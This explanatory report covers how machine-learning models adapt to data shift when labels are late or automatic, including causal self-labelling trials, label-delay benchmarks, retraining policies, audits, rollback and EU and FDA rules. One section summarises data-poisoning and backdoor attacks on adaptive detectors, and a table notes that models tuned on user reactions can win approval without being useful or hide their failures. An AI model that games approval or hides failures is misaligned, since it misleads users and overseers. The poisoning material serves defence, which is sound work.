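Self-labelling had no advantage without wind, but with wind it closed about half the gap between the best semi-supervised method and true labels. It also improved from 70.8% with 500 additional examples as more data accumulated, while the best semi-supervised result barely changed from 69.5%.

However, the simulation is a hard test for pseudo-labels because its starting positions come from a uniform distribution. They form no clusters, so self-training has no sparse region in which to place a decision boundary. The gap might be narrower on data with clear clusters.

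The second simulation tests joint causes. Two balls fall at random times and positions onto a flat surface and collide about half the time. The task model receives their starting positions and the interval between the drops, and predicts which of eight categories describes the distance and direction from the first ball's final position to the second's. Each ball has its own time-lag model. The system doesn't observe the collisions, because the starting conditions already determine them.

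Ren and colleagues trained the task model on 600 labelled examples and then added 25 batches of 360 self-labelled ones. They compared this method with five semi-supervised methods, without wind and at three wind strengths. Without wind, self-labelling improved gradually until it overtook the others. It was consistently ahead at the three wind strengths.

Both balls drift sideways before they fall, so a wrong lag gives a wrong starting position. When Ren and colleagues doubled and tripled the drift speed, self-labelling became less accurate but still outperformed the competing methods under wind. In the one-ball simulation, tripling the speed had not reduced accuracy, which means the test provides little evidence about how much timing errors matter.

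Randomising 10% of the detector's labels reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.32 percentage points at the lowest wind strength. Random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate, though, because they follow no consistent pattern. A real detector might always confuse the same two states, and the task model would then learn that mistake.

Adding random errors to the estimated lags slightly improved accuracy. Ren and colleagues explain that the time-lag models were trained without wind, so their estimates in wind were already wrong, and the random errors sometimes offset this. The added errors were randomly positive or negative, so the experiment does not show what happens when every lag gets longer, as might happen after a software update.

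### Trials on real machines

The strongest evidence of adaptation comes from a semiconductor clean room, where Ren tested the method on two machines between 8 April and 21 May 2021. In both tests, a camera recorded the workers and a power meter measured the machine's electricity use. The task model first trained on public recordings of everyday actions, such as typing, so moving it to the clean room created a real shift in camera angle, workers and surroundings.

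On the first machine, which workers operate through a keyboard, the task model started with 100 public examples per class and was 85.7% accurate on 1,346 hand-labelled test clips. Retraining on 39 clips per class that the system had collected by itself raised accuracy to 96.0% after two weeks, and retraining on 117 per class raised it to 98.2% by the end. The best of three methods that learn without labels reached 91.3% with the same data.

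The trial also showed a weakness in the assumption about lags. Over six weeks, the system labelled 76 clips from the moments when the machine's radio-frequency generator switched on, and 23 of them (30%) came from the wrong time. The lag varies because the machine's software checks the process before starting the generator. This variation caused the errors without any lasting change in the machine.

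A simple filter discarded clips that showed nobody, more than one person, or a person outside the area where workers operate the machine. This removed 22 of the 23 mistimed clips and left 117 positive examples, only one of them wrong. Accuracy was 98.2% with the filter and 96.1% without it, so the task model tolerated the errors fairly well. The filter catches a mistimed clip only if it looks obviously wrong, so a clip of a worker standing at the machine but doing something else will pass.

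The system labelled a clip as a negative example ("not operating") if the person was outside the operating area and the current task model also predicted "not operating". These labels are partly pseudo-labels, although the person's location provides a separate check.

The second machine, which deposits metal with an electron beam, was harder because its switches are in several places. Retraining on 141 clips per class raised accuracy from 75.2% to 85.1%, and 7.8% of the positive labels were wrong. Most of these errors came from clips in which one person stood in front of another, so the filter failed to detect both people.

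The effect can also supply distinctions that the original labels lacked. On the first machine, workers tended to hold the chamber handle with their left hand when they started the pump, but not when they started other components. The power signal showed which component had started, so Ren could split "operating" into two classes without manual labelling. The resulting three-class model was 91.4% accurate.

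The later trial with the 3D printer produced 200 self-labelled samples over three weeks. Ren and colleagues hand-labelled another 400 for validation and testing, and trained each model ten times. Average accuracy was 95.21% before adaptation and 98.33% with self-labelling. SoftMatch, a semi-supervised method, was the best alternative at 98.22%, while plain pseudo-labelling reduced accuracy to 90.05%.

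Self-labelling and SoftMatch differ by 0.11 points, which is less than one sample in 400 and much smaller than SoftMatch's standard deviation of 0.68 points between training runs. Ren and colleagues also report no observable shift in the data. The trial shows that the system can gather useful labels unattended for weeks, but it does not test adaptation.

Neither real-world trial covered a new kind of event. The task model can learn only the states that the effect detector distinguishes and the causal knowledge explains. In the 2025 version of the workshop study, Ren and colleagues suggest that people or large language models may have to help when something unknown happens, which would bring back some of the manual work.

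### Who has tested the method

All these experiments are small and come from Ren's group at the University of California, Irvine. The clean-room test for the first machine used clips of two people, and the test for the second used clips of one person. The group has published further work, including the book chapter *Interactive Causality-Enabled Adaptive Machine Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ren, Yen and colleagues, 2024), but no other group appears to have replicated the results. The university also has a commercial interest in the method. The University of California's *Automatic Data Annotation And Self-Learning Methods For Adaptive Machine Learning Applications* lists it as patent pending and suggests uses such as driver assistance.

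Replication is difficult partly because standard benchmarks consist of separate images or records, while this method needs continuous recordings of a cause and its known effect. Ren noted in 2023 that no public data set of this kind existed. A useful data set would record a machine before and after its response time changes, because that change is the most likely to mislead the time-lag model.

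## The three approaches in the same experiments

No published experiment appears to have compared pseudo-labels, late true labels and labels from domain knowledge on the same data. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains the most thorough comparison of late labels with methods that learn from unlabelled data, which used about 25,000 GPU hours.

### Late labels and newer unlabelled images

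They fed four collections of images to a model in order of time. Each step of the experiment went as follows:

1. The model receives a batch of new images and predicts their labels.
2. The true labels for the batch from d steps earlier arrive.
3. The model trains within a fixed computing budget. It may use all the labelled images so far and the newer images that still have no labels.

The score is the share of correct predictions over the whole stream. The baseline ignores unlabelled images and trains on the newest labelled batch and a random sample of older labelled images. All methods used ResNet18, a smaller version of the ResNet50 network used in the earlier experiments.

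The largest data set has 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, and the model predicts which of 712 places each one comes from. The others contain 430,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, satellite images labeled by land use, and 33,431 American high-school yearbook portraits, which the model classifies by gender. The table shows the accuracies at the longest delay, 100 steps, with the scores for immediate labels in the top row.

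| Training data | Photo locations | Landmarks | Satellite images | Yearbook portraits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without delay | 20.2% | 24.1% | 63.0% | 97.0% |
| Late labels only | 11.7% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Late labels and self-supervised learning | 11.6% | 12.7% | 53.6% | 65.3% |
| Late labels and pseudo-labels | 11.5% | 12.1% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Late labels and test-time adaptation | 8.6% | 9.0% | 43.8% | 66.8% |
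| Late labels, with replay of similar images | 13.1% | 22.9% | 58.9% | 64.6% |

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network without labels, here mostly by making its representations of two altered copies of an image more alike. Botos and colleagues tried 12 methods that use the unlabelled images, and the table shows the best of each type. None of the 12 consistently beat training on late labels alone. Test-time adaptation was the least accurate method on the first three data sets at every delay. On the portraits it was the most accurate, by up to 1.7 percentage points over the next-best method and 3.8 over late labels alone.

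A delay of 100 steps lasts about a day in the photo location stream, which has about 300,000 steps over seven or eight years, but 34 years in the portrait stream. With that delay, the model has no labels for more than a third of the portrait stream, and its predictions there are only guesses. Its accuracy also fell around 1970, when many male students began to wear their hair long. It recovered quickly with immediate labels and more slowly with delayed ones.

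Delaying labels by one day cut accuracy at predicting photo locations nearly in half, and about half of that loss appeared at a delay of 10 steps, or a couple of hours. Botos and colleagues cite evidence that images with the same label arrive in bursts, so a model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent answers without looking at the image. Part of the loss comes from losing this shortcut, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly photographs of a place go out of date.

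### Computing budgets and small networks

The unlabelled images were not useful, even though they were newer than any labelled ones. This was partly because of how Botos and colleagues measured compute. They set the compute budget in backward passes, the step in which a network computes how to change its weights. Pseudo-labelling trains on one pseudo-labelled image for every labelled one, so they counted each of its updates as twice the compute of a baseline update, and it could make only half as many updates. They also counted self-supervised learning updates as double.

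The comparison therefore measured whether a pass over new unlabelled images helps a model more than another pass over old labelled ones. This matters to a company that processes millions of images and has no spare computing power. A bank that retrains a small fraud filter overnight has plenty of computing power, so it would instead want to know whether the unlabelled payments help at all.

In a separate test on the first tenth of the photo locations, with a delay of 10 steps, Botos and colleagues gave the baseline and six self-supervised methods the same number of updates. With one update per step, the best self-supervised method reached 7.7% accuracy and the baseline 7.0%. With five updates per step, the figures were 9.6% and 7.5%. Three of the six methods beat the baseline and the other three did worse.

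The baseline hardly benefited from more computation, reaching 7.4% with ten updates per step. The self-supervised method reached 9.6% with five updates, which require the same amount of computation. With a large enough budget, self-supervised learning would therefore have outperformed the baseline at equal computation on this part of the stream, but the main experiment on photo locations allowed only two backward passes per step. The separate test did not include pseudo-labels, so it is unclear whether they would also have caught up.

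The accounting favoured unlabelled data in one respect, because it left out the computation needed to make predictions. Some test-time adaptation methods make predictions on up to 32 altered copies of each image, which would take a lot of computation in practice.

The results were also poor because the models were often wrong. A model with 12% accuracy on photo locations gives wrong pseudo-labels to about seven in eight images. Botos and colleagues did not test large pretrained networks like the one that self-training improved in the experiments by Rusak's team, so pseudo-labels from a strong pretrained model might still help.

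The experiments also used test-time adaptation outside its usual conditions. Botos and colleagues explain that these methods assume a fully trained model and plenty of unlabelled data from a single new distribution. Here the model was still learning, and each adaptation step used one batch. They also found that keeping the changes from adaptation interfered with training on true labels, so they adapted a fresh copy of the model for each batch of predictions and then discarded it.

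### Replaying old examples that resemble new ones

Botos and colleagues proposed using the unlabelled images only to decide which old labelled images to train on. Their method, importance weighted memory sampling (IWMS), replaces the newest labelled batch in each update with older images that it selects as follows:

1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. The method finds the stored images whose true label matches this prediction.
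3. It compares their internal features with those of the new image and draws one at random, with a higher chance for more similar images.
4. The model trains on the drawn image with its true label.

After a wrong prediction, the model trains on an irrelevant image, but that image's label is still correct, whereas a pseudo-label would be wrong. The method stores the features the network computed when it first saw each image, so comparing them takes less than 1% of the computing needed for prediction.

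This method is a form of re-weighting. When a bank signs up thousands of students who shop late at night, the method would train the filter mostly on old late-night purchases. It also makes the same assumptions as re-weighting, so during the gift-card scam it would select earlier gift-card purchases, nearly all of them legitimate, and teach the filter the same mistake again.

How much of the lost accuracy the method recovered depended on the data:

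- For landmarks, it recovered 100% of the loss at a delay of 10 steps and 87% at 100.
- For satellite images, it recovered 45% at the longest delay. At a delay of 10 steps it was more accurate than the baseline without any delay, with 64.0% against 63.0%.
- For photo locations, it recovered between 16% and 33%. Many of these photographs, such as close-ups of flowers or pictures of parties, do not show where they were taken, so a similar old photograph may come from anywhere.
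- For yearbook portraits, it recovered at most 5%. The stream is short, and old portraits are little help in predicting a new fashion.

On the landmark images, Botos and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. With a delay of 10 steps, the baseline's accuracy was 14.8%. Replacing its newest labelled batch with a second random sample of old images raised this to 18.4%, and choosing similar images instead raised it to 23.3%. More than 40% of the gain came from dropping the newest labels. The model had been overfitting to them, and they were already out of date. A bank could try the random sample first, because it needs no similarity measure.

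Matching the predicted label was just as important. When the method chose old images by similarity alone, accuracy was 15.7%, compared with 23.5% for the full procedure. Matching the label narrows the choice to a few images because there are 10,788 landmarks. If the only labels were "fraud" and "legitimate", most of a bank's stored payments would remain candidates.

This may help explain why the method did badly in Wang and You's later tests, which used small tables of data with two classes. On one credit data set, its error was 39.7%, against 35.1% for a classical learner that waited for the labels and 25.2% for their own method, DT-GOL. They blame blind adaptation during the delay. Pseudo-labels helped DT-GOL, whereas Botos and colleagues found them useless or harmful on most of their data. One likely reason is that DT-GOL's models are so small that an extra training step takes almost no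 computation.

### Benchmarks with natural shifts

Earlier benchmarks had also given disappointing results for unlabelled data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from new hospitals, photographs from new wildlife cameras and product reviews by new customers. The paper used the resulting benchmark, WILDS 2.0, to compare self-training, self-supervised learning and methods that try to make the network's features similar across environments. Many of them did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data.

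The only clear successes were on tissue slides and satellite images. The successful methods relied on altering images in ways that preserve the label, and researchers know fewer such alterations for text or molecules. Pseudo-labels are also hard to apply to tasks where the answer is a number, such as estimating a region's wealth from satellite images. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that success on the usual tests, such as moving from photographs to sketches, poorly predicts success on other shifts.

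*Wild-Time* (2022), the source of Botos and colleagues' satellite and yearbook data, compared how 13 approaches handled shifts over time on six tasks from areas including news and healthcare. None was consistently more robust to these shifts than standard training.

More recent work has not removed these limits. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) still describes adaptation on a stream as very sensitive to its settings and to the type of shift. According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), entropy minimisation relies on the observation that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. This is often true of fog on a traffic camera but not of a fraudster's new tactic. Niu and colleagues point out that methods which adapt any existing model at test time are convenient but learn from unreliable signals.

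### Forecasters that learn from late values

Forecasting is a useful test of late labels because the true values always arrive. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) examined four published methods that correct a frozen forecasting model as the true values come in. Researchers call this test-time adaptation, although the methods learn from labels. Each forecast covered the next 24 readings, so its last true value arrived 24 steps later.

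Many earlier evaluations let a method train on all the true values for its forecast period one step after the forecast, when most of them still lay in the future. Fentazi and colleagues found that this inflated the apparent gains of simple methods by up to 110%. On the ETTh2 stream, three of these methods seemed to beat a forecast that repeats the last reading, but all three did worse than it when they had to wait for the true values.

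With proper waiting, all four published methods improved on the frozen model on one of the five data sets. On each of the other four, at least one method was significantly worse than the frozen model, and the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%. On ETTh2, longer delays made every method with a measurable effect harmful, including Fentazi and colleagues' own simple correction.

Experiments with that correction also show a risk in choosing between models by their recent record. Fentazi and colleagues ran six versions of a simple linear correction, which forget old data at different speeds, alongside the frozen model's uncorrected forecast. Always using the version with the best record so far gave an error of 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on weather data, compared with 1.29 and 1.41 for the frozen model. Taking the median of the seven forecasts reduced the errors to 1.17 and 0.80.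 With a delay of d steps, a version can keep its good record for up to d steps after it starts to fail. A bank that switches to whichever filter did best on the latest disputes would run the same risk for months instead of hours.

### The cost of hand labels and self-labels

Ren and colleagues compared the costs of causal self-labelling and hand-labelling. They divide the gain in accuracy after deployment by the cost in dollars of electricity and labour:

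cost index = Δacc / (E + M)

Here E is the cost of electricity and M the cost of hand labels. If training on one sample takes t hours on a GPU that uses P kilowatts, and electricity costs r dollars per kilowatt-hour, then the electricity costs t P r. Self-labelling also needs one prediction from the effect detector and one from the time-lag model. If each takes a fraction α of the training time, the total is (1 + 2α) t P r per sample, with no labour cost. A hand-labelled sample costs t P r plus the price of a label, C. Self-labelling has the better index if

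Δacc_self / Δacc_hand ≥ β × (1 + 2α) t P r / (t P r + C)

where β is the number of self-labelled samples divided by the number of hand-labelled ones.

Ren and colleagues set C at $0.104, P at 0.4 and r at $0.09. They take α as 0.5 and β as 1, and assume that self-labelling achieves half the accuracy gain of hand-labelling. The condition then becomes

0.5 ≥ 0.072 t / (0.036 t + 0.104), so t ≤ 0.96 hours

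The paper reports 1.3 hours, but its stated inputs give slightly less than one hour. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because training ResNet50 takes about 0.27 seconds per image. Even with 15 times as many self-labelled samples, a quarter of the accuracy gain and α set to 0.9, the limit is about one minute.

Electricity is only a small part of the cost of computing. If a company instead rents its GPU for $2 an hour, the limit for the main case falls from 58 minutes to about one minute, which is still more than 200 times the time needed.

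The calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the system. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that self-labelling costs more before deployment, because someone has to label effects and time lags and train two extra models. In the clean-room trial, the system collected 234 clips for the first machine in six weeks. Labelling them by hand at $0.104 each would have cost about $24, much less than paying an engineer to install a power meter and write the software. But that price excludes finding the clips, and finding 117 button presses in six weeks of video takes far longer than labelling them. Self-labelling is therefore most attractive when the events are rare or the system runs for years on many machines.

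The index also favors cheap methods more than a buyer might want. Suppose hand labels raise accuracy by 4 points for $100, and self-labels raise it by 2 points for $1. The index for self-labels is 50 times higher, but a factory that loses thousands of dollars to each operating mistake would pay the $100. Ren and colleagues left pseudo-labels out of the calculation because they did not improve consistently with more data in the simulation. The calculation also omits late labels, which can be nearly free when they come from disputes or purchases.

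### Missing comparisons and the assumptions of each approach

Existing experiments compare only some pairs of methods. Botos's and Wang's teams compared late labels with pseudo-labels, and Ren's group compared pseudo-labels with causal self-labels. No study appears to have compared causal self-labels with late labels, rules or physical laws. No study appears to have tested all these methods on card payments with label delays of several months, either.

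The workshop with the 3D printer would be a good setting for a fuller comparison. Researchers could give each method the same video, release the hand labels after a chosen delay, and change the workers, the camera and later the printer's response time. Pseudo-labels should perform worst when the camera moves a long way, late labels when any change is sudden, and causal self-labels when the printer starts to respond more slowly.

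Without such an experiment, the choice between methods depends mainly on their assumptions. The table lists these assumptions for the methods in the previous sections.

| Source of labels | What must stay stable | How soon labels come | Shifts it can follow | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training and test-time adaptation | Classes form separate clusters that keep their labels, and the model is right about most inputs | At once | Changes in appearance, best in small steps | Computing | Confident mistakes grow, sometimes until the model collapses |
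| Late true labels | The relation between input and label, over the length of the delay | After hours to years | Any kind, if the delay-to-drift ratio is low | Waiting | The model learns last season's patterns |
| Late labels with replay of similar examples | Old labels still apply to similar inputs, and similar inputs exist | Old labels are ready at once | Covariate shift and some label shift | Storage and a little computing | Nothing in storage resembles the new inputs |
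| Early outcomes with a correction for delay | The distribution of delays | After minutes to days | Changes in how often the outcome occurs | A model of the delay | Slower customers look like fewer customers |
| User reactions | The link between a reaction and what the designers want | After seconds to days | Changes in users' needs and tastes | Random audits and careful rewards | The model earns approval without being useful, or hides its failures |
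| Rules and language models as labellers | The accuracy of each rule, and independent mistakes | At once | Any kind that leaves the rules true | Experts' time to write and update rules | Rules that share a mistake outvote a correct one |
| Physical laws and other sensors | The law, or the reliability of the labelling sensor | At once, or when the sensor reaches the spot | Changes in how the scene looks | Equipment and engineering | Outputs satisfy the law without using the input, or copy the sensor's blind spots |
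| Causal self-labelling | The causal relation and its time lag | When the effect occurs | Changes in how the cause looks or develops | An effect sensor and two extra models | The label lands on the wrong moment |

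## Checking and releasing a retrained model

A bank with new labels for its fraud filter still has to decide when to retrain, how to keep the filter from getting worse at what it already does well, and whether the new version is good enough to release. The last decision is the hardest because automatic labels are a poor test of a model trained on them.

### When to retrain

Retraining costs computing power and staff time, and the new model may be worse than the old one. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, compares this cost, C, with the loss B from keeping a stale model in service. If p is the probability that the data have really shifted, retraining pays when

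p × B > C, or p > C / B

Suppose retraining and checking the filter costs €10,000, a stale filter costs the bank €2,000 a day, and the next planned retraining is 20 days away. Replacing a stale filter now would then avoid €40,000 in losses (B). The bank should therefore retrain now if it thinks a shift is more than 25% likely. Katz recommends doubling and halving the cost estimates to see whether the decision changes.

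The inequality applies only if retraining removes the whole loss. If disputes take months to arrive, a filter retrained today learns mostly from old fraud and might remove only a fifth of the loss. Even if the shift were certain, retraining would then save at most €8,000, which is less than it costs. The bank would do better to pay analysts for fresh labels.

Many companies instead retrain on a fixed schedule or when an alarm sounds. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared a schedule with two alarms. One sounds when the recent error rate exceeds a threshold, and the other, ADWIN, when the error rate changes significantly. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after a concept shift halfway through a synthetic stream of 10,000 examples, with the model frozen between retrainings. (Dasari calls the incremental shift gradual.)

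| Policy | Sudden shift | Incremental shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Random fluctuations before the shift triggered at least two thirds of the threshold alarm's retrainings. ADWIN often missed the incremental shift because the error rate rose too slowly. The alarms did better on recurring shifts, but that difference could be due to chance.

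Fraud is especially hard for alarms that monitor the error rate, because the error rate fluctuates a lot when fraud is rare. When Dasari tested ADWIN on the IEEE-CIS fraud data, false alarms used up all the allowed retrainings in 51 of 54 settings. Labels arrived immediately in these experiments, and Dasari expects alarms to perform worse when labels are late.

The policies hardly differed when the model also made a small update after every label. On the synthetic stream, a model that made these updates but never fully retrained was 77.4% accurate, against 77.1% with the fixed schedule. Dasari tested only a small linear model, so large networks may behave differently.

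A fixed number of retrainings does not show whether each one was worth its price. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore minimise

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

where α = c / (eN), c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. If retraining costs €10,000, an error costs €10 and the model makes 100,000 predictions per period, α is 0.01. Retraining then pays if it lowers the error rates of the coming periods by more than one percentage point in total.

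One method fits a simple regression to the error rates of past models and uses it to forecast those of current and future ones. It retrains when a pessimistic forecast of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. Across a range of values for α, it had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets, and on all seven it beat a method that searches past data for the best fixed schedule. Shift alarms did poorly when retraining was expensive because they don't account for its cost.

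The forecasts were still far from perfect. On electricity data with α at 0.1, the method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. The best schedule, chosen with perfect knowledge of the future, called for 5.6 retrainings and reached 83%. The method also needs labelled data from every period and several earlier models, which a bank with a new filter would not have.

### Updating without forgetting

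A model that retrains only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier. On Dasari's loan data, scheduled retraining on a small recent sample gave 70.2% accuracy, slightly below the 71.5% of a model that only made small updates. Replay reduces this loss by mixing stored examples into training:

L = (1 − λ) × (loss on new examples) + λ × (loss on stored examples)

A larger λ protects old knowledge but slows adaptation. After a concept shift, some of the stored labels are out of date. Suppose the training data contain 50 recent gift-card purchases, of which 30% are fraudulent, and 450 stored ones, of which 1% are. The combined fraud rate is (15 + 4.5) / 500 = 3.9%, so a filter that blocks payments with a predicted fraud probability above 10% will keep approving them. The bank should drop the stored gift-card purchases and keep replaying the other stored payments.

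Another option is to update only part of the model, such as its last layer. This limits forgetting and needs fewer labels, but the model can learn only patterns based on features its unchanged layers already detect. If those layers don't detect the type of merchant, updating the last layer will not teach the filter about gift cards.

The bank should also keep a copy of the source model. It can serve as a frozen teacher or a reset point during self-training, and as a baseline for every later version. Because the source model becomes outdated, the bank should keep the latest version that passed a check against true labels as well.

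### Why automatic labels cannot validate the model

Suppose a bank labels payments with a rule that mislabels 10% of them, all of the same kind. The bank trains a filter on the rule's labels and holds some of them back for testing. A filter that copies the rule, including its mistakes, scores 100% on this test, while a perfect filter scores 90%. The bank would release the worse filter, and holding back more labels would only make the bank more confident in that choice.

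Random mistakes in the test labels do less harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a filter with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%, and one with 88% scores 80.4%. The better filter still scores higher, although the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6.

Labels from a different source than the training labels make a better test of a retrained model. A bank can check a self-trained fraud filter against customer disputes, for example, but these cover payments from months ago and leave out blocked ones. Accuracy estimates based on the filter's own confidence miss the errors it makes with high confidence, so the bank also needs some recent labels from people who investigate the payments.

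### How many hand labels an audit needs

Suppose a model was 90% accurate and the owner wants to detect a fall to 88%. The owner accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of randomly chosen inputs to label is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.88,

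n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.325) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,470

At five minutes per label, this is about three weeks of work for one person. With only 200 labels, the standard error is 2.1 points, so a 2-point fall would be hard to tell from chance. The calculation treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, each of the two samples needs about 3,030 labels.

The bank needs to know what share of frauds its fraud filter catches, but a random sample of 1,470 payments contains only about three frauds. Detecting a fall in this share from 60% to 50% takes about 150 frauds, or 75,000 random payments. The bank can save work by checking high-scoring payments more often and applying inverse-probability weights, as the lender did with its audits. But frauds with low scores will still be rare in the sample, and each will have a large weight.

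The bank also has to keep the audit labels out of training, or they stop being an independent test. Choosing the best of 20 versions on the same audit sample causes a similar problem, because the chosen version's score is partly luck. If the bank audits every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it should expect two or three false alarms a year.

### Running the new model beside the old

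In a silent run, the new model scores live inputs while the old one still makes the decisions. Comparing their accuracy then takes far fewer labels, because only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference.

Suppose there are two classes, the models disagree on 6% of inputs, and the new model is 2 points less accurate. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so the old model alone is right on 4% of all inputs and the new model alone on 2%. The old model is therefore right in two thirds of the disagreements. About 54 labelled disagreements are enough to distinguish this from an even split, with the same error risks as before. Collecting them takes about 900 inputs.

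This shortcut gives no information about inputs on which the models agree. During the gift-card scam, the old filter and a new one trained on its pseudo-labels would both approve the fraudulent purchases. So the bank still needs a random sample of payments, or at least a sample that includes payments both filters approve.

A silent run also cannot show how people will react to the new model's decisions. If the old filter blocks a payment that the new one would approve, an analyst has to check which was right.

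Katz suggests continuously running a small model alongside the main one and retraining it often on recent data. If the small model clearly beats the main one, the data have probably shifted. If both do badly, the problem may be in the labels or in the software that prepares the data.

### Gradual release and rollback

After a silent run, the bank can let the new filter decide on 1% of payments, then 10%, then all of them. With a million payments a day, the first stage covers 10,000 payments, about 20 of them fraudulent. If the new filter blocks 0.3% of legitimate payments instead of the expected 0.1%, it will block about 20 more customers on the first day, and some will complain at once.

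Missed fraud takes much longer to detect. This group takes more than a week to accumulate 150 frauds, and the disputes arrive over the following months. A first week without problems is therefore good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed fraud. Early reactions can also mislead, as when test users liked a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew days after releasing it.

If the new filter does badly, the bank can roll back to the previous version. It should store the model's weights together with the blocking threshold and the data-preparation code, because old weights may not work with new input features. It should also record which version produced each pseudo-label, so that it can remove the faulty version's labels from the training data. Otherwise the next retraining will bring back that version's mistakes.

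Like the automatic resets in test-time adaptation, a rollback undoes a bad update but not the shift that prompted it.

### Poisoned training data

Automatic labelling lets outsiders influence the training data, since anyone who can make a payment can add an example. Deliberately adding misleading examples is called *data poisoning*.

Test-time adaptation is especially vulnerable to malicious inputs because it trains on whatever data arrives. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews evidence that a small share of malicious inputs in a batch can manipulate methods that recompute normalisation statistics or minimise entropy. These methods process a batch together, so one input can change the predictions for others. According to *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), an attacker can cause errors on chosen inputs without making the model worse overall.

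A small share of poisoned data can do great damage. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour. When poisoned samples made up 5% of the data, the tool merged its 40 groups into one.

Retraining on unusual examples can also help an attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies malware detectors that retrain on the samples that have drifted most from the old data, so poisoned samples that look unfamiliar are the most likely to be selected. The attack plants a *backdoor*, which makes the detector misclassify the attacker's samples only when they contain a certain pattern. The detector still works well on other inputs, so an ordinary audit sample is unlikely to reveal the problem.

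One defence is to filter the data before training, as *TraceGuard* (2026) does for pairs of images and texts. In one test, attackers varied the wording of the poisoned texts to avoid detection. The filter removed 5% of the data, including all the poisoned pairs and 4.7% of the clean ones. Another kind of attack remained effective and became harder to detect when the attackers adapted it to the filter.

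A bank can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. If no merchant can supply more than 0.1% of the examples, an attacker needs at least 50 merchants to supply 5%. Poisoning costs more when labels come from disputes than when they are pseudo-labels, because an attacker who wants gift-card purchases to look safe has to pay for many that nobody will dispute.

### Rules for models that change after approval

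Regulators usually assess a fixed product, which fits poorly with a model that keeps changing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaces a December 2024 version. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely effects.

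The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. For example, a company could plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners and state in advance which tests each version must pass. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

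The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

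The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, for example when a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. High-risk systems must have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation before release.

The FDA reviews the plan, whereas for most high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it covers the lender's model but not the bank's fraud filter.

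These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The start date for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*.

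It is also unclear how the rules apply to routine retraining. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that regularly retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification may depend on how broadly the provider described future changes in the first assessment. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

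CERRE also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and two others use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them. Each system can pass its own check while the three work less well together, and the Act does not make clear who would have to test them in combination.
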